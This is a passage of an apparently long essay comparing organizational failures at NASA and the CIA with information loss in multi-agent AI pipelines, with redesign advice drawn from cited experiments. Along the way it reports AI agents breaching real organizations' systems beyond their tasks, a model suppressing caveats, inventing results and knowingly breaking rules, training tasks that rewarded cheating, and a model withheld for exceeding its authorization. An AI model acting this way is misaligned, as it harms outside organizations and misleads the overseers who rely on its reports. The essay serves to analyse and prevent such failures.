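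More serious cases followed the same pattern. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In its September system card, Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught these incidents and its own alignment tests did not. It also lists weak spots in its main behavioral audit, including very long tasks and those that involve several agents.

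The dates don't show whether the agents had mentioned the breaches in their reports. If they had, the main fault was that nobody read the reports in time. If they hadn't, a reviewer would have had to notice from the record of the agents' actions that a system belonged to a real organization, which is harder when everyone believes the test is isolated.

OpenAI also learned late what its agents had done. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI had the relevant records throughout, but according to the technical report it published in August, it did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

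*Four AI Escapes Just Redefined "Responsible AI"*, from the consultancy Forrester, blames these incidents on poor governance and argues that no model malfunctioned. That seems too generous to the models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents joined the Hugging Face attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Better governance might still have stopped them sooner.

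### Telling people outside the company

A company may know about an incident before the people affected by it do. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a June intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and told the Australian government on September 10.

These dates contain two delays. At least a month passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery of it. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay.

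A company may need some of that time to confirm what happened and find out whom to tell. The delay was structural secrecy if the news was moving between security staff, lawyers and managers who each thought another would handle it, but not if someone at OpenAI decided to hold the information back. The dates fit either explanation. Either way, the Australian government could not act on something OpenAI already knew.

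Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussions and a near-final draft of the system card's alignment chapter, then asked whether the draft left out anything important. The model judged the draft accurate but had reservations about what the draft included. For example, the draft described one outside incident in detail but covered two related observations only in general terms. Anthropic replied that it needed other organizations' permission to describe those two, and that it considered them less worrying. This was not an independent audit, since the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, but it found a gap that readers could not have seen.

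### Are AI companies getting used to warning signs?

Johann Rehberger's essay, which Willison shared in December 2025, gives a broader explanation of why warnings go unheeded. Rehberger argues that AI companies treat language models' output as reliable even though the models do not consistently follow instructions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies gradually relax or skip human oversight. They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison wondered whether anyone would care before a case of real harm made headlines.

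A company that takes a risk has normalized deviance only if it first recognized a warning sign and then grew used to it.

In its system card, Anthropic lists cases in which Mythos 5.1 suppressed caveats, invented results and knowingly broke rules, then comments that these issues are consistent with earlier models and do not indicate significant misalignment. A safety official in Houston dismissed the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia on similar grounds. Comparing a model with its predecessor can show whether the problem is getting worse, but not whether either model is safe.

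Anthropic improved its checks on training tasks but did not recheck older tasks that had already passed. When it later audited the tasks in which models operate a computer, it found that around half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed those tasks from future training but released the model that had already trained on them.

In other respects Anthropic avoided normalizing the incidents it disclosed in July. After them, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", whereas NASA's managers had treated each safe return as a reason for more confidence.

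The pauses of 2026 are also evidence against Rehberger's argument, but weaker evidence than they might seem. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies acted after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. NASA also stopped flying after it lost Challenger, but it later came to accept foam falling from the shuttle's fuel tank.

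A later decision by OpenAI is stronger evidence. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI made this decision before any customer had used the model.

The misconfigured tests at Anthropic don't settle the question. Rehberger would be right about that case if employees had seen earlier signs that the tests were reaching real systems and had decided the signs were harmless. But if nobody had looked, employees had no warning to get used to.

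## Where does the comparison between organizations and pipelines fail?

Unlike people at NASA, agents have no careers to protect, and many pipelines have no memory of past successes that could make a warning seem routine. Agents that run the same model also tend to miss the same things, so showing the evidence to a second agent may help less than showing it to a second colleague. Engineers can also rearrange a pipeline and run it again, or replace it with a single model that reads everything. The comparison holds best when the evidence has to stay divided because one model can't use all of it or isn't allowed to see all of it.

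### What an analogy has to show

Vaughan defines an analogy as a correspondence in some respects between things that are otherwise unlike, and treats how far they correspond as an empirical question. She draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who argued in 1963 that analogies let scientists extend a theory to a new subject, revise it and predict what they will find.

Vaughan's own analogy was between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The day after Columbia broke up, the shuttle program manager showed reporters a large piece of foam and said of earlier foam strikes, "We were comfortable with it." The remark astonished Vaughan because it fitted her account of Challenger's O-rings so well. But she relied on the investigation's evidence to conclude that the political, economic, organizational and cultural causes of the two accidents matched, even though the people had changed.

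Vaughan was comparing NASA with itself. An AI pipeline has much less in common with NASA, so each assumption behind comparing a pipeline with an organization needs to be tested separately. If one assumption fails, only the explanations that depend on it need to be dropped.

### Agents have no careers

People at NASA and the CIA had reason to fear ridicule or losing their positions if they raised doubts. Reid and colleagues call accountability a crucial difference between employees and agents, because agents don't answer for what they do. An agent can't lose its job for raising an objection or for hiding a problem.

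Training and instructions may still produce behavior that looks like caution or loyalty. Language models tend to agree with others even when this makes them less accurate, which developers call sycophancy. Reid and colleagues warn that sycophancy can reinforce itself in a group, since every agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the rest.

They also describe an imaginary retailer with two agents, one that tries to keep every product in stock and one that tries to avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. When the cash agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both can meet their targets while the company loses its bulk discounts. Conflicting targets are enough to cause this, even if neither agent has any loyalty to a department.

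Reid and colleagues think agents with separate targets might also withhold information, and might do so more as they get better at pursuing those targets. This was mostly a prediction. Writing in July 2025, they thought unreliable agents were a greater risk to organizations than scheming ones.

The evidence since then is mixed. Claude Mythos 5.1 usually didn't tell users when it had copied a solution, as one would expect if its training rewarded working code and gave it no reason to disclose the source. But a model that didn't regard the source as important would behave the same way.

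The HiddenBench experiments are better evidence that pipelines can lose information without any motive for silence. The agents had the same goal and nothing to gain by withholding facts, yet most of their private facts never came up. The reassurance a manager can give a frightened engineer would not have helped these agents.

### A stored log still needs a reader

Investigators learned about the Challenger teleconference largely from people's memories of it, whereas a pipeline can store every message word for word. Engineers can also stop a pipeline partway and, as Reid and colleagues suggest, ask each agent what it believes about the state of the task. If someone had asked Linda Ham the same question on the ninth day of Columbia's flight, her answer might have shown that she thought the engineers' analysis was complete. But an agent's answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because models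 don't always describe their own behavior accurately.

Storing messages is not enough to catch failures. OpenAI had the records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face for days before it concluded that the agents were responsible. Even a careful reader can miss a failure if an agent never contacted another agent that needed its information, because there is no message to find. A reader can also miss a misunderstanding, because the message may look clear even though the recipient misread it.

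In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the substation is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. NASA's managers blurred the meaning of "accepted risk" in a similar way.

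Reid and colleagues recommend having another language model search the logs for ambiguous terms. That would help with "stable" only if the second model didn't make the same mistake.

### Colleagues who share every blind spot

Vaughan argues that NASA's structure kept the history of the O-rings from outsiders who might have judged it differently. A pipeline may have no such outsider, because every agent may run the same model, and a second copy may accept whatever the first one accepted.

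Gradient Institute, the Australian research organization that published Reid and colleagues' report, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the danger that agents with the same flaw will agree confidently on the same wrong answer. The institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that people treat agreement between reviewers as evidence because they assume the reviewers could have disagreed. When agents share a flaw, their agreement on a wrong answer looks to an operator like a successful check. Models from different companies can share flaws too, since they learn from overlapping data by similar methods.

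Suppose three checkers each miss 10 percent of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fault in 1,000. If they all miss the same faults, they will miss one in ten, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out what happens when many copies of a model vote. Let ε be the chance that one copy is wrong, and let ρ be the chance that all the copies stand or fall together instead of erring independently. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong falls toward

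ρε

and no further. With ε at 5.5 percent and ρ at 0.12, the limit is about 0.7 percent. If the copies' errors are related in some other way, the same correlation can leave an error rate as high as 3.1 percent.

Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), apparently the same study, found more agreement between models that were more accurate or that shared characteristics such as a developer's design. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, matched on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

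Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

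Polling more models therefore may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 chose the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer, but with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include the right answer about 98.7 percent of the time.

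People in organizations also share blind spots. Most of the CIA's weapons analysts, for example, made the same assumptions about Iraq. But an organization can hire someone with a different background, while a pipeline's designer may have only a few models to choose from, all with similar weaknesses.

Giving a copy different evidence can restore some independence, as when Waites withheld the sources from one of his two checkers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the converse point that a critic does not provide outside verification if it sees the same misleading material as the agent it checks.

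### Who remembers the safe returns?

NASA's booster group compared each new case of damage with the damage it had already accepted. A pipeline that starts every task with an empty context window can't do this. If the school heater pipeline missed a recall last week and no fire followed, that outcome can't affect this week's run, which has no record of it.

A pipeline without memory also has no record of the recall. A person who sees a slightly odd test result every week may eventually realize that something is wrong, but the pipeline processes each result without any information from earlier runs. It avoids the normalization of deviance only because it can't detect a trend.

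Some pipelines do keep notes from one task to the next, and a note that an alarm was harmless could have the same effect as NASA's "Acceptable Risk" label. Earlier work can also affect later work within a single long task. Anchan and Sen cite experiments in which models' accuracy fell as a task went on, partly because earlier errors in their working text made further errors more likely.

The people who run a pipeline remember its successes even if the agents don't. Reid and colleagues warn that operators come to trust an automated system too much when it works most of the time. Operators may also lose the skill to check it. A project manager might approve an agent's technical designs based on schedule and cost without knowing enough engineering to notice a security flaw. So normalization of deviance remains a danger for the whole operation, but one to look for among the operators.

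### Running the same case again

Researchers who suspect that a pipeline's structure caused an error can change only the structure and run the same task again. NASA couldn't repeat the Challenger teleconference with the line unmuted. Vaughan had two accidents to compare, but they were 17 years apart and much else had changed in between.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They used the same tools and instructions throughout and matched the amount of computation. The structures were single agents, agents that worked separately, agents that talked as equals, agents under an orchestrator, and a mixture of the last two.

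Researchers estimated that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, but only 4.4 under an orchestrator. Vaughan lists hierarchy as a source of structural secrecy, yet here it also seems to have helped catch mistakes. The estimates are indirect because the researchers derived them from the agents' text.

Anchan and Sen compared runs in which an agent continued its task with matching runs in which it passed a summary to a fresh agent. This let them attribute the difference in accuracy to a single handoff, using a kind of evidence that no accident investigator has had.

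Simulated versions of such tests take less compute but are harder to interpret. In *OrchBench*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) have a model plan how to divide as many as 1,000 subtasks, then calculate, without running any agents, how well the plan would work. They conclude that preserving important information matters more than adding agents. But their simulator halves the quality of any needed result that a plan fails to pass on, so the conclusion is partly built into the simulator. The simulated scores correlated with the quality of real runs at 0.816, but across only six models, and leaving out one of them reduced the correlation to 0.421.

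Rerunning a case also works only if someone has noticed the failure and kept the material the pipeline used. If the heater pipeline searches the live web, the recall notice may have moved by the time anyone reruns the case.

### Could one model do the whole job?

No one person at NASA could ever have known everything its engineers knew, but a pipeline's designer may be able to give all the evidence to one model, so that none is lost in handoffs between agents.

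In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue from the data processing inequality that agents' messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they are based on. A single agent that makes perfect use of that material should therefore do at least as well as any group that works from messages about it.

The test used questions that require linking several facts, such as finding a person and then the place where that person's employer was founded. Single agents and five kinds of multi-agent system had the same limits on how much text they could use for reasoning. The single agents performed best, or were statistically tied with the best, at every limit except the lowest, where the models barely reasoned.

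A single agent can lose information too. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a chain of agents, both using Gemini-2.5-Flash. In nine of the 72 questions that the chain got right and the single agent got wrong, the single agent had written the correct answer in its working text but left it out of its final answer. The chain did the same in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right.

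The argument also depends on the agent using all its material well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the context with random words, the chain did better than the single agent. Models also tend to become less reliable on ordinary long tasks as their context grows. Anchan and Sen call this loss of reliability the attention tax, and the loss at each handoff the handoff tax.

In their example, agents check a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent gets about 1 percent of transactions wrong. An agent that does them all reaches 5 percent by the 22nd transaction and 19 percent by the 100th. Each handoff to a fresh agent spoils the result about 2 percent of the time. If one agent's reliability declines steadily, a chain of fresh agents wins once the number of steps exceeds

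2(h + λs) / (λk)

where h is the loss at each handoff, λ the loss from each extra token of working text, s the length of the summary passed on, and k the number of tokens each step adds. With their figures, the chain pulls ahead at 22 transactions. For a ledger of 10, the formula's assumptions imply that one agent would get everything right 84 percent of the time and the chain 75 percent. For a ledger of 50, the figures would be about 6 and 22 percent.

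Those numbers are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also measured both taxes with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. They predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would overtake a single agent at a depth of 10. The chain won at depths of 20, 50 and 100, but they tested no depth below 20, so they didn't show that a single agent wins on short ledgers.

A skilled designer can make a large difference. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six programs that design multi-agent systems automatically in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. Asking one model the same question five times and taking the majority answer usually worked better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But a system designed by experts did far better than the majority vote on a task where investors' transactions were hidden in long tables of share prices. The system gave each investor's data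 to separate agents, while an ordinary program directed the work and picked the winner, so some of the gain may have come from that ordinary program.

The table gives the percentage of correct or successful results in several of these comparisons.

| Task | Source | One model | Divided system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Kim and colleagues | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Planning in a crafting game | Kim and colleagues | 56.8% | 28.2% |
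| Software repairs | Kim and colleagues | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Questions with several linked facts | Tran and Kiela | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| Share prices, with GPT-5 | Jwalapuram and colleagues | 57.0% | 96.5% |

Dividing the work helped when its parts were separate. In the financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In the crafting game, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the blocks and finish in three steps, but the divided system assigned an agent to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

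Most of these results come from 2025 models, and stronger models may need less help. Anchan and Sen expect single agents to remain competitive on longer tasks as models get better at using long contexts. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found no significant benefit from subagents, parallel agents or messages between agents when a strong agent worked on machine-learning engineering.

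Developers are nevertheless building larger groups. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the maximum number of subagents in the Kimi models rose from 100 in K2.5 to 300 in K2.6, although Anthropic warns in its documentation of diminishing returns beyond a handful of agents. The inequality doesn't rule out a benefit from larger groups, because subagents searching in parallel can bring back evidence that a single agent wouldn't have had time to find.

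### The parts that survive

The comparison still holds where there is a good reason to divide the evidence among agents. The material may be too long for one model to use well, or the law may forbid one agent to read both medical and payroll records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* considers division most defensible in cases like the second, where the agents have different permissions, owners, sensors or expertise. A fact can then stay with the agent that found it, or be left out of a summary, even when no agent withholds it out of fear or disloyalty.

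Hierarchy may also appear in AI pipelines, even when nobody designs it. *Avalon-M1* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a team of agents had only messaging tools and the task of writing mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. About a dozen helpers became leaders of smaller groups, forming a layer between the main agent and the rest. A team running the same model on a different task stayed flat. The task seems to have influenced the structure, though models also learn about hierarchies from human writing.

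Vaughan's explanations based on schedule pressure, deference and growing comfort with risk apply much better to the company running the pipeline than to the pipeline itself. The company is an ordinary organization, and its managers may never see a warning that its software has stored.

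## Which lessons about filtering carry over to pipeline design?

In tests, most lessons about filtering in organizations also helped AI pipelines. Pipelines did much better when they kept warnings in separate fields, checked reports against their sources, or checked that they had enough evidence before deciding. But most of these tests used small models or invented tasks. Each remedy also adds text, steps or delay, and the benefit could disappear when the deciding model was able to do the same work itself. Better evidence did not always lead to better answers.

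### Send the evidence with the conclusion

During Columbia's flight, the mission managers heard the engineers' conclusion without seeing the slides behind it. A pipeline can avoid this by sending each claim with the passage that supports it, or at least a link to it.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through five agents in a row, each of which summarized the claim for the next. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claims. In one version of the experiment, the agents received only the previous summary. In the other, they also received a record of the claim's source, evidence and unsupported status, and of the steps it had been through.

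Without the record, 62.7 percent of the claims still had their original meaning at the end when all five agents ran the same model, and 31.3 percent did when five different models took turns. With the record, the shares were 97.0 and 95.7 percent.

The source and evidence may not explain all of the improvement. Agents with the record had to return the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged them to copy it. Cao and Dou also did not measure whether anyone treated the claims more cautiously. An unsupported claim that passes through five handoffs unchanged is still unsupported, so the record helps only if the last reader uses it.

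The record makes every message longer, and agents can damage it. Mistral 7B, the fourth model in the mixed chain, returned it intact only 64.6 percent of the time. A link takes less space than a passage, but it helps only if the source stays available and the reader opens it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agent systems, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain.

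Shi, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) that an agent that barely preferred one option can send the same request as an agent that was certain. Every model they tested became less overconfident when it received a signal of the sender's uncertainty. But the receiver can't learn from a single confidence score whether the evidence is weak, the question is ambiguous or the sources conflict, so it can't tell whether to search again or ask the user.

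### Give caveats a field of their own

Don McCormack told Columbia's managers that the engineers' analysis was uncertain, but Linda Ham left this out when she restated his conclusion. An AI pipeline would be less likely to lose a caveat like this if it stored the caveat in a separate field from the conclusion.

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a similar loss of restrictions on private information, such as "do not include in the final report". They scored how well summaries preserved these restrictions, where 1 means that every restriction survived word for word. Summaries with no length limit scored about 0.80. With a maximum of 25 words, the score fell to about 0.57, although the summaries still contained nearly all the facts needed for the task.

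The wording of the limits also mattered. When a summary contained only a vague limit, such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed the private information in 73 percent of cases. With an explicit restriction, each of the three models tested revealed it less than 15 percent of the time. A separate list of who was allowed to see each fact worked best, with no leaks in 48 cases on either of the two main models.

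But Wang and colleagues took that list from their own answer key. When they put wrong entries in it, the private information leaked in 44 of 48 cases. A separate field therefore protects a caveat only if someone fills it in correctly.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that should stop an action. In one example, an agent has to send a document to a vendor before a deadline, but security staff have not approved it. A reviewer notices this. The next agent's note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the last agent tries to send the document.

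In all 1,296 main test runs, the reviewer correctly identified the problem. The warning kept its force every time the pipeline passed it on directly. When a note left the approval for the next agent to handle, the warning lost its force in 76.7 percent of runs, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 percent.

They then took 64 of the resulting notes, most of them defective, and added four fields: a label indicating that the action must stop, the unmet condition, the person who could settle it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. With only the other three fields and no stop label, the rate fell to 7.0 percent.

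The experiment's design partly ensured the stop label's success, because the last agent had instructions to treat explicit stops as binding and caveats as advice. The experiment shows that a label works when the receiving agent has instructions to obey it. In practice, someone who raises a caveat, such as an engineer who doubts a model, may not specify whether anyone has to stop.

Even when agents were asked to preserve the fields, their summaries weakened 27.8 percent of the warnings, although no forbidden actions followed. An ordinary program that copies the fields would be safer than a model that rewrites them.

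Engineers should inspect the notes as well as the final actions. When Sun and colleagues told the last agent to check for authorization, forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent, but 95.3 percent of the notes were still defective, and another agent without that instruction could act on them.

If no agent can remove a caveat, caveats pile up until the reader skips them. The pipeline therefore needs a rule for who can remove a caveat, and on what evidence. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, includes a handoff record that lists obstacles and current restrictions. The person taking over must accept the record.

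### Let the deciding component ask questions

Ham asked four colleagues whether anyone needed pictures of the wing, but she did not ask the team that wanted them. Downs thought problems like this were why organizations needed ways to bypass intermediate levels. In a pipeline, the orchestrator could query a subagent directly instead of relying on its report. Chu and Shen's lookup test showed how much direct queries can help when the agent that needs a fact specifies what it is looking for.

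Babu and colleagues' Consilience system also decides whom to ask and when to continue. After each message, every agent estimates how likely each answer is. A controller uses these estimates and the discussion so far to work out, for example, how much the agents disagree and whether they have become confident without new evidence.

The controller can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or speak up if it has said little. It sends challenges and questions about disagreement to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's average, and requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least.

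On HiddenBench, 15 models averaged 84.3 percent with a controller that followed fixed rules, compared with 28.5 percent when the agents simply took turns. Removing the request that brings in quiet agents lowered scores the most. Some of the improvement may have come from the controller's wording, which explicitly asked for facts that nobody had mentioned.

It is less clear when a discussion should stop. Babu and colleagues say that smaller models benefited when the controller could end the discussion with a vote, because they tended to drift in longer discussions. But the smallest model's accuracy fell from 33.3 to 22.2 percent with this option. On the travel-planning tasks, it raised average accuracy from 61.5 to 66.8 percent.

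The full version of Consilience takes a lot of computation because it tries all four requests before choosing one. With four agents, it generates four trial messages and sixteen new sets of estimates for each message it keeps. The trials provide a statistical guarantee that the controller's choice will usually score close to the best available one on the researchers' own measure of progress, but the guarantee does not cover the answer. For the 12 models with published results for both versions, the rule-based controller averaged about 82 percent without the trials and 83 percent with them.

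Asking for facts does not ensure that anyone uses them well. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial, in which the researchers committed to their main comparison in advance. They recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five. Each group had to choose one of three cities for a sporting event. The 30 facts about the cities formed a hidden profile, in which each person's share favored the wrong city.

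In some groups, GPT-4o acted as a facilitator. It had none of the facts, but every 90 seconds it sent a message to organize the discussion and encourage people to contribute. These groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. Every member contributed something new in 61 percent of them, compared with 39 percent of the groups without help.

The groups with GPT-4o did not make better decisions. Twenty-three percent of them chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of the groups without help, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About 60 percent of groups, with or without GPT-4o, would have chosen the best city if they had simply counted the good and bad points they mentioned. People seem to have given more weight to facts about the city they had first preferred.

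Participants also found GPT-4o more distracting than human facilitators. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans. In a pipeline, questions similarly add text and waiting time, and context compaction may have removed the details needed to answer a question before it arrives.

### Make sure the evidence is complete enough

Thiokol's engineers did not have the seal temperatures for every earlier shuttle flight when they argued against launching Challenger. A checklist could have shown that the figures were missing. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests using forms to reveal missing information in pipelines. In its example, a blank departure airport field prompts a travel-booking agent to request the airport instead of using the head office as the default starting point.

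In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) studied when to change the rules by which agents share information and when to use a stronger model instead. As part of this work, Han tested how complete the evidence needs to be. One task had 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each with a clue such as "the answer is neither K nor E". Agents copied the clues from their cards, and the system checked each copy against the card before adding it to a shared table. A model then chose an answer from the table.

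| How Han distributed the cards | Decisive clues in the table | Tables with only one possible answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents with 2 cards each | 35.7% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 agents with 4 cards each | 76.0% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 agents with 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When coverage was complete, Llama 3.1 8B with the checked table beat the larger Llama 3.3 70B without it by 58 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 72). Both systems had the same cards and could call their model five times. Han used 50 versions of the task.

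When the table held only 76 percent of the decisive clues, those clues were usually still enough to rule out all but one answer. So a pipeline should check whether the evidence it has settles the question, instead of waiting for every item.

That was easy in Han's task because a program could count the remaining answers. In a real investigation, a checklist can include only what its designer thought of. For example, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had no instruction to look for suspects learning to fly large jets. A strict checklist can also delay a decision because an unimportant item is blank.

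### Check a report before accepting it

The Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on Curveball's reports without judging whether he was reliable. A pipeline could instead check each report against its source before using it.

Han tested this by putting invalid clues into the shared pool. The model got every case right when the system rejected those clues, but none right when it had to reason from the contaminated pool with the same number of calls.

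In another task, several reports repeated one misleading clue, much as one source can appear in several intelligence articles. The small Llama model with checked evidence beat the larger one without checked evidence by 68 points (55 to 81).

The checker also has to look at the meaning. In 30 cases, Han included a report that had the correct format but reversed the original clue's meaning. Comparing reports with the original clues raised accuracy by 50 points (30 to 70) over checking the format alone. Analysts who could judge only whether Curveball's story was consistent and plausible were in a similar position to the format checker.

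Checking every report means reading the sources again, so a designer might check only a sample. Han simulated agents that could gain by reporting something false. When the system audited 10 percent of their reports, the group's accuracy rose from 26.5 to 53.5 percent. Penalties made no difference when audits could not detect false reports. This follows almost directly from the setup, since an undetected lie is never penalized, but the situation is realistic. The Americans, for example, could not check Curveball's story by questioning him.

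When Han tested actual language models, the Llama and Mistral models never misreported in 2,400 decisions, whether or not they faced an audit. Han therefore did not run the larger version of the experiment. These results support checking for mistakes more than checking for lies, although other models might behave differently.

### Don't send everything

NASA's reviewers received more paperwork than they could absorb. If a pipeline adds sources, caveats and answers to every message, its orchestrator may have the same problem. The alternative is to send a limited amount of carefully chosen evidence.

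Han compared ways of choosing passages for 300 questions that each required two to four linked facts. Each method selected the same number of passages. A method that followed connections between names found 13.5 percentage points more of the needed passages than an ordinary keyword search. A model trained to rank passages found another 7.0 points.

Better passages did not clearly improve the answers. The method that followed names raised accuracy by 7.9 points over keyword search, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.3 points to a gain of 30.2. Han used three models to generate answers for only 21 or 30 questions in these tests, so the tests could easily have missed a real improvement.

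Models also did 6.7 points better (1.0 to 12.8) when Han gave them the evidence as ordinary passages in order than when they received the same evidence in a structured record. Adding fields for every kind of information may therefore make the evidence harder to use.

Removing bad evidence helped more than reorganizing good evidence in another of Han's tests, which used 60 questions based on simulated reports. Auditing a quarter of the reports raised accuracy from 46.7 to 80.0 percent. Reorganizing the reports the system had accepted made no detectable difference.

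The results from Consilience also suggest that sending everything at once isn't always best. On HiddenBench, the 15 models scored about 11 points higher with the rule-based controller than when every agent had all the facts but did not discuss them. But discussion also gave the agents more chances to reason, so the smaller amount of text may not explain the difference.

Any selection can still leave out the important passage. A pipeline can reduce this risk by storing the rest of the evidence where the orchestrator can open it. But the orchestrator must first detect that something may be missing.

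### When a stronger model can do the work itself

Some of these remedies make no difference if the deciding model is good enough. To test whether a rule itself was helping, Han calculated

Γ = τ⁺ − τ⁻

where τ⁺ is the improvement when the rule works as intended, and τ⁻ is the improvement when Han deliberately breaks the information it relies on. For example, a rule that sends questions to experts might receive meaningless credentials. If the pipeline improves just as much with meaningless credentials as with real ones, knowing who the experts are did not help.

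For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Γ was zero in all three of Han's tasks: keeping a shared record up to date, finding the right expert, and handling reports from agents with their own interests. Han concludes that the model could work out what it needed from the original records. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed some of the help, and DeepSeek V3.2 benefited a lot. Each result comes from only ten paired cases, so Han could have missed small effects.

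Weaker models did not always benefit either. When Han tested the shared record with Qwen 9B, Mistral 24B and Qwen 235B, Γ was 15, 15 and 30 percentage points. Han used just 20 cases for each model, and only the Qwen 235B result was clearly above zero.

A designer should therefore retest each remedy when a new model arrives, and remove it if it no longer helps. This applies mainly to remedies that help a model work with evidence it already has, because even a stronger model can't use evidence it never receives.

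### Redesigning a pipeline that lost a caveat

Suppose the school's heater question goes to a pipeline with three steps. A reader studies test reports, a summarizer condenses its findings, and a writer answers the business manager. One laboratory found that Heater B did not overheat, but tested it only on a circuit with no other appliances. The school's old wiring puts several classrooms on each circuit. The pipeline recommends Heater B for every classroom without mentioning this limit of the test.

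The engineers first check what each step passed on and find that the reader included the condition but the summarizer dropped it. As a control, they then give the writer the full laboratory report. If the writer still recommends Heater B without a warning, better summaries won't be enough. If it identifies the problem, the engineers change the handoffs.

| Step | What it passed on before | What it passes on after the redesign |
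|---|---|---|
| Reader | Heater B did not overheat on a circuit of its own | The same finding, with a link to the page and a separate field: "Do not recommend for shared circuits" |
| Summarizer | Heater B did not overheat | A shorter finding; a program copies the link and the field unchanged |
| Writer | Buy Heater B for every classroom | Heater B is suitable only where it has its own circuit; a question to the manager about which rooms do |

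The field contains an explicit restriction because a phrase such as "use with care" would be easy to ignore. A checker compares the entry with the laboratory's report, since a wrong entry could be worse than none. If the reader finds no condition, it must write "none stated", so that a blank field means the reader did not look. The writer can also ask the reader whether any other laboratory tested two heaters on one circuit.

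If the reader returns 40 findings of 15 words each, the summarizer receives 600 words. Adding a 30-word field to every finding would triple that to 1,800. If only five findings have a condition that could change the recommendation, adding the field to just those five brings the total to 750. But the reader then has to judge which conditions matter, and the summarizer's earlier error shows that a model can misjudge this. The engineers therefore keep the links for all 40 findings so the writer can open the other 35.

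They test the redesign by running the old and new pipelines many times and checking the summaries separately from the answers. They also create a second version of the laboratory report, in which Heater B passed the test on a shared circuit. Given that version, the new pipeline should recommend the heater for every classroom. If it still warns about shared circuits, it has become more cautious without using the evidence any better.

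## Which lessons about escalation carry over to pipeline design?

Most of the methods organizations use to keep warnings from getting lost can be adapted to an AI pipeline. A subagent can have its own route to a person, and an ordinary program can stop an orchestrator from deleting an objection. But a route that loses fewer true warnings usually delivers more false ones, and someone has to read them all. NASA's experience since the Columbia accident also suggests that people who can raise concerns independently struggle to persuade managers who have already made up their minds.

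### Three reviewers and a warning

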